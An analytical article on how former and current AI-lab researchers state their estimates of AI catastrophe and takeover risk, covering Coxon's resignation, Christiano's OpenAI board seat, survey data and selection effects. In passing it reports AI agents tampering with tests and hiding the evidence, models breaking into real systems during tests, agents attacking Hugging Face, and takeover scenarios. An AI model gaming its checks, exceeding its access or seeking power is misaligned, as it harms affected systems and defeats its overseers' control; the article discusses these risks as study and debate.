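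The three witnesses gave the same general warning, but Turner's estimate is less than half the 70% that Kokotajlo gave in July for a catastrophe in which AI takes control.

| Who and when | Position | Figure or words | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 8 September | Had just left Anthropic | "Could" | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September | At Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
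| Marks, September | At Anthropic | "Could" | Extinction or something similarly bad | "The next few years" |
| Irving, 3 October | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | None |
| Coxon, 5 October | Formerly at OpenAI and Anthropic | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control | On the current path |
| Turner, 5 October | Formerly at Google DeepMind | "Roughly one in three" | AI takeover | None |

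Hubinger, who had stayed, gave the lowest number in the table, but he was also answering the narrowest question. The same person could make both his statement and Coxon's without contradiction. For example, someone might put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 55%, think half of this risk falls within ten years, and expect half of those cases to kill everyone within the same period. That person would put the chance of everyone being killed within ten years at 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14%.

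The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give a probability for the worst case, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Dwyer had a point, since an estimate doesn't matter to a decision if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. But Dwyer also said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Applying that standard requires someone to judge how likely failure is, at least for the next model.

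The hearing also gives some support to Coxon's claim about measured public language. A month earlier, Hubinger had given a figure in a personal post. Anthropic's representative at the hearing, Logan Graham, said that getting AI wrong "has real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust". Few people would guess from his statement that the company's head of alignment science thought everyone might die. Graham wasn't necessarily hiding anything, because company representatives speak for an organisation whose members disagree.

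### Marketing, missing evidence and ordinary security

Some people suspected that the warnings were advertising. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a public offering that might value it at nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own. One reader of Newport's blog thought developers let such fears grow because the fears make the technology seem revolutionary. Another thought the big labs wanted regulation that would keep smaller rivals out. A third replied that the cost of building frontier models already keeps most companies out, so new rules would add little.

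Coxon replied that he had left before his shares vested and "no longer [had] anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer about Anthropic, but he still owned part of OpenAI and might profit if talk of superhuman AI attracted investors there. However, he had also called OpenAI irresponsible and raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to increase the value of his shares.

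The charge is stronger against employees who stayed, since many of them will gain if their company's shares do well. But a good advertisement would present the company as able to handle the danger, and Hubinger told the public that Anthropic had no plan for it. "No public relations team would have signed off on" that, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Christiano and Kokotajlo had also given much higher estimates years earlier, when no lab was about to go public. Anthropic may still benefit from a reputation for honesty, but employees can be sincere while being useful to their employer, and a claim made for selfish reasons may be true.

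Others objected that Coxon had offered too little evidence. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the posts contained no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring warning signs and no names. Forlini also quoted two other journalists with similar complaints. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" that would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg pointed out that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about its practices that the public didn't know.

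Krietzberg's description is fair, which limits what readers can learn from the posts. Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had no misconduct there to reveal. He objected to a strategy that the companies follow openly. But his claim that executives are more frightened in private depends on evidence that he alone had heard, and he gave readers no way to check it.

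Forlini also complained that he proposed no remedy. That is too strong, since he had mentioned agreements to slow down and a temporary ban. But he did not say who would enforce a ban, which models it would cover or how anyone would know when to lift it. Forlini still thought the posts had value, partly because a warning with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

The enormous audience is little evidence of whether the warnings are true. Lichtenberg points out that several more senior people had said much the same since 2023, and suggests that the public was readier to listen in 2026 because so many people had turned against data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one.

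Newport, a computer scientist, was angrier at the employees who stayed than at Coxon. He described them as people who believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He thinks the real danger is limited to agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do, and that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

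Newport's proposal might well prevent some harm, but he misread Hubinger, who had said that present models posed little risk and that the danger would come from recursive self-improvement. The two disagree about what future systems will be able to do. Hubinger's estimate is far too high if Newport is right about that. But if Newport is wrong, banning one kind of agent will not be enough, because labs also want AI that can do research for long periods without supervision.

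Security experts made a calmer case for tighter oversight. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He wouldn't predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own field. But if the immediate danger is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, much is already known about keeping intruders out. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less confident in old methods, because defenders developed them against human attackers and now face thousands of agents that coordinate and run around the clock.

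Anthropic's own analysis supports both the security experts and the alignment researchers. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it described these incidents mostly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better isolation could have contained the models, but it wouldn't have changed how they reasoned once they found a way out.

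## September to November 2026: Paul Christiano returns to OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He had given risk estimates as an OpenAI employee in 2019 and as an outsider in 2023, and he now gave new ones as a board member. Few other researchers who left frontier labs have spoken from all three positions.

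Christiano also joined the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He kept a post as a technical adviser to the US government, where he takes no part in evaluating models or in anything that concerns OpenAI.

In a memorandum agreed with California's attorney general, OpenAI said the committee could require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised California and Delaware that it would put safety and security decisions before financial ones. The Foundation can also replace the company's directors, but when Christiano arrived, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, sat on the company's board too.

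The power to halt releases may not be enough to address the danger Christiano describes, which could arise while AI is doing research inside the company, before any customer uses it. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was still testing them. The committee can demand safety measures for internal work, but its power to stop that work is less explicit.

### Why he expects danger soon

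Christiano begins his argument in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that its models might be able to do all of this research within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

Full automation would start recursive self-improvement, but new ideas may get harder to find, and testing them takes computing power, which is limited. If automated researchers double their output in four months and each later doubling takes 20% less time, five doublings take about 13 months. If each later doubling instead takes 20% more time, five doublings take about 30 months and progress keeps slowing.

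Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might be strong enough to make progress accelerate. In that case, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that much improvement would produce superintelligence.

Developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some behaviour and training makes it more likely. An agent rewarded when its programs pass a set of tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests and hide the evidence. Christiano worries that agents trained to maximise reward will undermine human control and seek power in pursuit of goals that were associated with reward in training. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and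 he thinks recent incidents suggest it is also a practical problem.

A sudden acceleration would make alignment technically harder, and failure would quickly become more harmful because the systems would be so much more powerful. If developers reach superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

The strength of the feedback is the least certain part of this. In November Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are strong evidence that AI can do original research. But a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a new training method may need weeks of experiments on expensive chips, so AI research may speed up less than mathematics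 has. It is also a large step from cheating on a test to seeking lasting power, and the incidents so far are much better evidence of cheating than of seeking power.

Christiano has some hope for alignment. According to the introduction to a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better scoring systems to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the acceleration. Several weak approaches could still give a good chance of success together. If three approaches each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but they would probably tend to fail together.

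### From 4% to a coin flip

In a footnote to his September statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these all-things-considered estimates and wrote that they expressed his subjective beliefs and his rough sense of how big the problem was. He did not claim to have a model that gave precise or stable numbers.

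Over three nights two months later, he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton organises in Toronto. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards.

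Patel published his interview the following week, and Christiano gave more figures in it.

| When | Figure or words | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None |
| 9 September | 15% | The same | Three years | None |
| November, Toronto | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | Developers build as fast as they can |
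| November, Toronto | "Exceptionally high" | AI takeover | Three years | Realistic policy responses |
| 16 November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year | None |
| 16 November | "Significantly more than" 10% | AI takeover | One year | No precautions that slow developers much |
| 16 November | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence exists | One year | Developers don't slow down |

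The coin-flip estimate is consistent with the 15%, because it applies to the fastest possible development, while the 15% also covers other paths. If there were a 20% chance of the fastest path and a 6% risk otherwise, the total would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%. But few people would call 6% "exceptionally high", so his three-year estimate had probably risen since September.

The one-year estimates are easier to compare because neither has a condition attached. Constantin's headline gives the November figure as "about 10%", which is a fair summary of a loose remark. Christiano could have loosely rounded his September estimate of 4% to 10% too, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The September figure allowed for other people's opinions, but he didn't say whether the November one did. Some of the increase could therefore come from comparing an adjusted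 estimate with an impression, as with Hinton's two figures.

He had probably become more worried, though. He told Patel that his concerns came especially from "the last few weeks", and that a hypothetical risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months".

If by "significantly more than" 10% he means 15 to 20%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the one-in-three chance he gives superintelligence, then he expects a takeover within the year in about half the cases where superintelligence arrives.

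The change since 2023 is much larger. That year he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover at any time. Multiplying the two gives a takeover risk of about 3% by 2030. Even if he had thought early AI was twice as dangerous, the result would be below 7%. In September 2026 he gave 15% for a period that ends before 2030.

Most of this increase comes from his timelines. Semafor described him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in 2023 he had already imagined about a year of accelerating change, which is not so different from the six months he describes now. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

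### The 20% that wasn't his

Many readers saw a different number in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, which quoted Christiano as saying there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally. The remark came from a tweet by Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

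Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, had correctly attributed the words to Shlegeris four days before Wilkins's article. Wilkins cited Dellinger for another quotation but placed Shlegeris's words between two quotations from Christiano, as if all three came from the lecture. He also wrote that the coin flip was about "the next year or so", although Christiano had said three years.

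Shlegeris's 20% therefore can't show that Christiano changed his mind or contradicted himself. It also includes collateral damage, such as major wars or the release of bioweapons, as well as takeover. Someone could agree with both men by putting the chance of a takeover within a year at 10% and the chance of such damage without a takeover at another 10%.

Christiano did tell his audience that, for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die" was an AI accident. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted this accurately, but Wells's subtitle turned it into a prediction that AI "will probably kill most of us". The most likely cause of death need not be likelier than all the others together. If 20% of the audience would die of heart disease in a world without AI accidents, and no other cause killed more, AI would become the most likely cause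 once its probability p satisfied:

p > 0.2 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 17%. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, so he could have said something similar then if he expected his audience to live long enough to see such AI.

### A pause on better algorithms

Christiano's call to action in the November interview was more specific than anything in his September statement. He wanted labs to stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they could protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said.

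His reason was that a lab may need to slow down later, when its AI is close to superintelligence and starts to behave dangerously. If an adversary has stolen the model or the methods behind it by then, slowing down only lets the adversary take the lead. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of the labs' work on algorithms. He thought better security would take at least months and perhaps a year.

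A pause has a drawback if rivals keep improving their own algorithms during it. Christiano's argument is stronger if those rivals depend heavily on stolen or leaked American methods, because a pause would then slow them too. He admitted that few people shared his view, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

### Did the appointment soften his words?

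Readers who discussed the September statement online accepted that Christiano was writing more gently because he had become a director. One found the gentler tone funny so soon after front-page reports of AI agents committing crimes. Another thought readers should know about the softening so they could work out what he would otherwise have written. A third said new directors usually make such compromises, but found the statement stark compared with Christiano's earlier writing, perhaps because the danger now seemed much closer.

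The first reader and the third could both be right, since a board seat may make someone's words milder while the news makes them harsher. Nobody can know what Christiano would have written that month as an outsider. His later remarks show that any softening had limits. While still on the board, he said publicly that AI might well take over within three years and that OpenAI should stop some of its central research.

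The appointment seems to restrict what he says about OpenAI more than what he says about the risk. In September he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular. He said that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He spoke to Patel as a private citizen and didn't say where anyone at the company stood on a pause. The old exit agreement had restricted former staff in much the same way.

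A harsher critic in the online discussion wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with low integrity. The critic thought AI companies had captured much of the safety community, and that Christiano had in effect committed himself not to discuss those companies honestly. Christiano stayed silent about his exit agreement for two years after OpenAI started releasing people from theirs, which gives this charge some support. His November remarks are evidence against it, at least on the size of the danger and the companies' poor security, but they can't show whether he would reveal misconduct he learned about as a director.

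### The case for joining

Christiano said he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. But a single developer can slow its own work, publish evidence about the danger and help write shared safety standards. An expert on the committee can press for all three.

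Some participants in the discussion defended the choice. One considered technical work for OpenAI unethical but thought a seat on its safety committee was defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the seat proved useless. Another thought it was good for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions, even though they would lose their public voice, while others stayed independent, and had the impression that Christiano had given up much of his public voice years earlier, when he joined the government.

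Dellinger was less satisfied, and thought that someone who believes OpenAI's technology could destroy humanity owes the public more than warnings and promises of better oversight. Christiano had asked people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his presence means little until the committee delays a model or forces a change the company would not otherwise have made.

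## Were the views hidden, or did the worried leave?

Nine of the people described so far gave some evidence, both before and after leaving, of what they thought about AI risk or about how their employer handled it.

| Who and where | Last view inside | First view outside | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI | 2019: failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation | 2021: 10% or 20% worse | A fairly steady view, with nothing hidden |
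| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | March 2023: extinction is "not inconceivable" | May 2023: AI may surpass people in five to 20 years | Change of mind, then brief concealment |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2023: about 80% for "doom" | June 2024: 70% for a catastrophe | Selection, in part |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | 2023: p(doom) between 10% and 90% | May 2024: safety comes second to products | Concealment of a complaint; unclear about risk |
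| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | By early 2024: afraid AI could wipe out humanity, according to a press report | June 2024: starts a company to build safe superintelligence | Unclear |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024: no lab is ready for AGI | Since then: harsher words for OpenAI | Slight concealment |
| Richard Ngo, OpenAI | Co-wrote a paper on how AI might learn to deceive people and seek power | November 2024: finds it harder to trust that his work there helps the world | Change of mind about the company |
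| Yann LeCun, Meta | 2024: below 0.01% | After leaving: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | A steady view |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | July 2026: signs a letter about AI outrunning human control | September 2026: AI's builders believe it "could kill us all" | Unclear |

Only Hinton clearly became more alarmed about AI itself around the time he left. Leike and Brundage seem to have held back some criticism of OpenAI, and Ngo lost trust in it, but none of the three announced a higher risk estimate when they left.

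The table is biased against finding concealment, because it can't include anyone who kept completely quiet while employed. William Saunders, Steven Adler and David Robinson all gave warnings after leaving OpenAI, but none of them has a well-known earlier estimate for comparison.

### Selection with invented numbers

This invented example shows how much selection alone could raise the estimates the public hears. A lab employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. The more worried researchers are, the more likely they are to leave in a given year and, if they leave, to publish an estimate.

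| | Hold 2% | Hold 10% | Hold 50% | Total | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.2% |
| Chance of leaving that year | 10% | 12% | 20% | | |
| Leavers | 60 | 36 | 20 | 116 | 12.8% |
| Stayers | 540 | 264 | 80 | 884 | 8.7% |
| Chance that a leaver publishes a number | 1% | 10% | 50% | | |
| Leavers who publish | 0.6 | 3.6 | 10 | About 14 | 38% |

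Each mean weights the three estimates by the number of people who hold them. For the leavers, this gives:

(60 × 2 + 36 × 10 + 20 × 50) / 116 ≈ 12.8%

The public hears from about 14 former employees whose risk estimates average 38%, four times the average at the lab they left, even though nobody hid or changed their views.

Leaving raises the mean estimate by less than four points, and speaking raises it by another 25. The published estimates would still average 33% if all three groups left at the same rate and differed only in how often they spoke, but only 12.8% if they left at different rates and were equally likely to speak.

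Editors can raise the average estimate further by choosing whom to cover. If newspapers covered half of the people who published an estimate of 50%, a tenth of those who published 10% and almost none of the others, the estimates they reported would average 47%.

Most of the worried people in this example are still at the lab, where eighty hold the 50% view, eight for every leaver who publishes it. Selection is therefore a good explanation only if labs have many worried staff. If an honest survey of a lab found nobody with an estimate above 20%, it would be more likely that the alarmed people who left had changed their minds.

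If the lab hired nobody and people kept leaving at these rates, the average risk estimate among remaining staff would fall from 9.2% to 7.2% in five years, and the share who put the risk at 50% would fall from 10% to 6%. A lab could easily cancel this out by continuing to recruit from safety organisations.

An outsider who knew how often researchers with each risk estimate leave and publish could work out how many people at the lab hold that estimate. A researcher whose estimate is 50% has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of leaving and publishing that year, so the ten who do so represent 100 researchers. By the same calculation, the 3.6 people whose estimate is 10% represent 300. But nobody knows these rates for a real lab, and an outsider would have to infer the views of the 600 least worried researchers from one person or none.

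Selection also doesn't make an estimate wrong. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 50%, the ten alarmed researchers who left are right and the average researcher who stayed is much too calm. Selection is a reason not to treat the people who speak as typical of their colleagues, but whether they are right depends on their arguments. The people who worry most could be those who have studied the danger longest or those who are anxious by temperament.

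### How many left, and how many spoke

The best-known count from a real lab is Kokotajlo's. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up".

OpenAI's safety staff shrank by about 47%, and Kokotajlo said this happened steadily during 2024. The company's founders left much more slowly. Fortune (2024) reported that three of the original 11 remained in September 2024, almost nine years after they started the company, a departure rate of about 14% a year. At that rate, a team of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, while the safety staff lost about 14.

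Comparing them with OpenAI's other employees is harder. Obsolete's *End of an Era* notes that by the time Brundage left, most of the staff had not worked there during the November 2023 board crisis. But OpenAI had grown from 770 employees to 1,700, so about 55% would have been new even if nobody had left. Obsolete also puts the loss among safety staff at more than half, slightly above Kokotajlo's figures.

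Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count depends on whom he considered AGI safety staff. Still, a loss of even a third would be high. It suggests that safety staff were more likely to leave OpenAI that year than most of their colleagues. It doesn't show that the most worried of them left, because the 16 who stayed had chosen the same speciality. They may have trusted the company more, had fewer outside offers, or thought they could do more good by staying. OpenAI also dissolved the superalignment team in May, which gave its members a reason to leave whatever they thought of the risk.

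Few of those who left said much. Goldman names ten of them, including Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman, another co-founder. Leike publicly attacked OpenAI's priorities, but most of the other nine left without a well-known warning. Kokotajlo's 70% seems to be the only new probability from a departing OpenAI safety researcher that the press reported widely that summer. If about 14 people had left, the one who published a number was 7% of them, compared with 12% in the invented example. Exit agreements may have kept some of the others quiet, but OpenAI began releasing people from them in May.

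Several of the quieter leavers went to work for competitors. By July 2026, Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were at Anthropic, and Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, an AI company run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. A survey of today's labs would count them as current staff, even though an article about OpenAI would count them as having left. They evidently didn't conclude that nobody should work at a company that builds advanced AI.

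### What staff told a surveyor in 2021

In May 2021, a survey by a MIRI researcher came close to directly comparing OpenAI's current and former staff. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk for their estimates, and 44 (38%) replied. He removed their names before publishing the answers.

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

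For the second cause, the median estimate among respondents who named OpenAI as their employer was 26%, and the average was about 21%. MIRI's staff averaged 80%, and those who left the employer question blank averaged about 45%.

Bensinger also sent the survey to people who had recently left OpenAI, but he didn't report their answers separately, and 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer. Some of the former OpenAI staff may be among those 17, whose average estimate was about twice that of OpenAI's current staff. But the group could also include people from MIRI, so the gap is poor evidence that people who had left were more worried. Nobody named DeepMind, although its staff were on his list.

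Christiano had left OpenAI a few months earlier. Later that year, he said that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is only roughly comparable to the anonymous estimates from OpenAI's staff, because expected loss isn't the same as the probability of a drastic loss. But his figure was no higher than theirs, which suggests he wasn't more worried than his former colleagues.

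Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities wrote many more substantive comments, even though respondents had no reporters to impress or employer to offend. He didn't know why, but the pattern fits the invented example, in which worried people are much more likely to speak.

In 2017 he had also predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would see more than a 10% chance of losing much of the future's value because of unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of these organisations did (58%). The sample is small, and opinion may have shifted in four years, but he seems to have overestimated how worried his colleagues were even though he knew the field well. This is a reason to be cautious when Coxon, Kokotajlo or Samuel Marks describes what other people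 at the labs believe.

The wording of the question mattered a lot. One respondent gave 50% for the second cause, but said a narrower reading might lower that to 15%. A similar survey that year by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, which didn't include OpenAI or DeepMind, produced a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI.

The low response rate adds more doubt. If the 73 people who didn't answer were much less worried than the 44 who did, the typical researcher was less worried than the published medians suggest. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that his own well-known pessimism might have influenced those who did. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have separated current lab staff from former staff, so Bensinger's survey is still the closest to a comparison.

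### The letter of July 2026

Five years later, a much larger group of stayers spoke publicly. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

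They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The Decoder points out that they didn't call for a pause. They said companies were close to automating AI research, that AI's abilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

On the first day, 867 people signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. So about 76% were willing to let their employer see their signature. Only one of the five current lab employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter gave a name.

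The 2024 letter was riskier to sign than the 2026 letter because it made demands of the labs themselves. The 2026 signatories addressed their request to the government, and they included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees risked little by agreeing with their bosses. Their willingness to sign by name shows that labs tolerated this worry, though perhaps not others.

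Of the first 1,134 signatures, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, so the differences must reflect what people work on and how their colleagues talk about risk, as well as company size. An estimate of what "lab staff" believe depends heavily on which lab the sample comes from.

The signatories made the same request but held different views of the risk. They included Amodei, who had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%; Victoria Krakovna of Google, who had put the chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%; and Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated a 5% risk in 2021 and has since joined Anthropic. Seventy people added comments on the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes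 were the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't consider the pace dangerous yet, but thought automated research could make it so.

Some signatories were fairly blunt about their own employer or industry. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks much more likely. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, wrote that most industry leaders saw an "uncomfortably high probability" that things could go terribly wrong, though he didn't say how he knew. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, as Coxon once did, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

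The invented example would lead us to expect a large group like this, of worried researchers who hadn't left. The group is also hard to reconcile with a strong form of concealment, in which staff can't admit to serious worry until they resign. Public concern from people still at the labs wasn't new in 2026. In 2023, three lab chiefs, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", according to TIME. Hinton signed it too, soon after leaving Google. A weaker form of concealment could still be common, in which people admit that there is a danger but not how large they think it is.

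Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee six weeks before resigning, so he had already voiced some of his worry under his own name. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had signed as an OpenAI employee. According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three said the company had punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may have frightened their colleagues, so silence from OpenAI's staff since October is weaker evidence of calm than their silence in July was.

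### Private records that became public

The best evidence of concealment would be a dated private document, such as an email in which a researcher put the risk at 50% in the same week they told reporters 10%. Journalists and lawyers have made many private communications at OpenAI public, and the parts that have attracted attention are more about Altman and the company's procedures than the size of the risk.

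Fortune (2025) repeats two remarks from an Atlantic article by Karen Hao. In 2023 Murati told staff that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button for AGI". When the board dismissed Altman that November, employees rallied behind the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Murati publicly joined in. Her support for her colleagues was consistent with her doubts about Altman, but no outsider could have guessed those doubts from the slogan.

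More came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, and the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late. In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She also said Altman was creating chaos and described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

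This is serious evidence about how OpenAI made safety decisions, and the public didn't have it while Murati worked there. She was running a competitor by the time she testified, but she was under oath. If her account is correct, it supports what Kokotajlo and Saunders said in 2024, that they couldn't trust OpenAI to behave responsibly, with evidence from the top of the company that neither of them could have cited. But someone who believes all of her testimony could still put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% or at 60%.

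Rosie Campbell also testified, at the request of Musk's lawyers. She said her team had worried especially about concentrations of power, in which a few companies would have far too much control (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her farewell message in 2024 was about whether OpenAI's safety methods were good enough for more powerful systems. In her testimony she described a danger that the message had not emphasized, but she was recalling her team's concerns two years later.

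Employees were less secretive with one another. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had argued about whether the company was developing AI safely enough before the board dismissed Altman. Those disagreements were on some employees' minds at a hurried meeting after the dismissal, where Sutskever answered questions. Views like these were hidden only from the public, so a departing researcher who repeats them is telling outsiders what colleagues already knew.

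Public declarations from the same week are a poor guide to what people thought. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Brundage was among the earliest. Obsolete spoke to at least one person who signed and later changed their mind as more information came out. Many signers presumably wanted to keep their jobs and shares, or to keep the company together. Several left over safety within the next year, so the letter doesn't show that more than 90% of the staff trusted Altman.

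The trial was a limited search for hidden risk estimates because Musk's lawyers wanted evidence that OpenAI had broken its promises. A researcher's private p(doom) would have helped them only if the company had ignored it. The lack of a well-known email revealing a high private estimate, such as 50%, is therefore weak evidence that no such email exists. The best dated record of any departed researcher's estimate is still Kokotajlo's 2021 review of Carlsmith's report.

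### Motives on each side of the door

Researchers who leave can gain from sounding alarmed. Some join organisations that campaign on AI risk, whose donors tend to share their fears. Critics of AI safety research made this complaint to Goldman in 2024, pointing to the research's funding from groups with ties to effective altruism. Those who leave can also gain attention. Coxon went from obscurity to more than 100 million views in days, which probably would not have happened with a milder post.

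Researchers who leave to start or join a competing lab have a different motive, because they benefit if the old lab looks careless but not if the public decides that nobody can build advanced AI safely. According to a book by Hao that Fortune cites, the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" while building a company whose selling point was greater care. Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within months, or $100 million per employee by Fortune's calculation, which investors wouldn't have paid for a founder who thought the project was hopeless.

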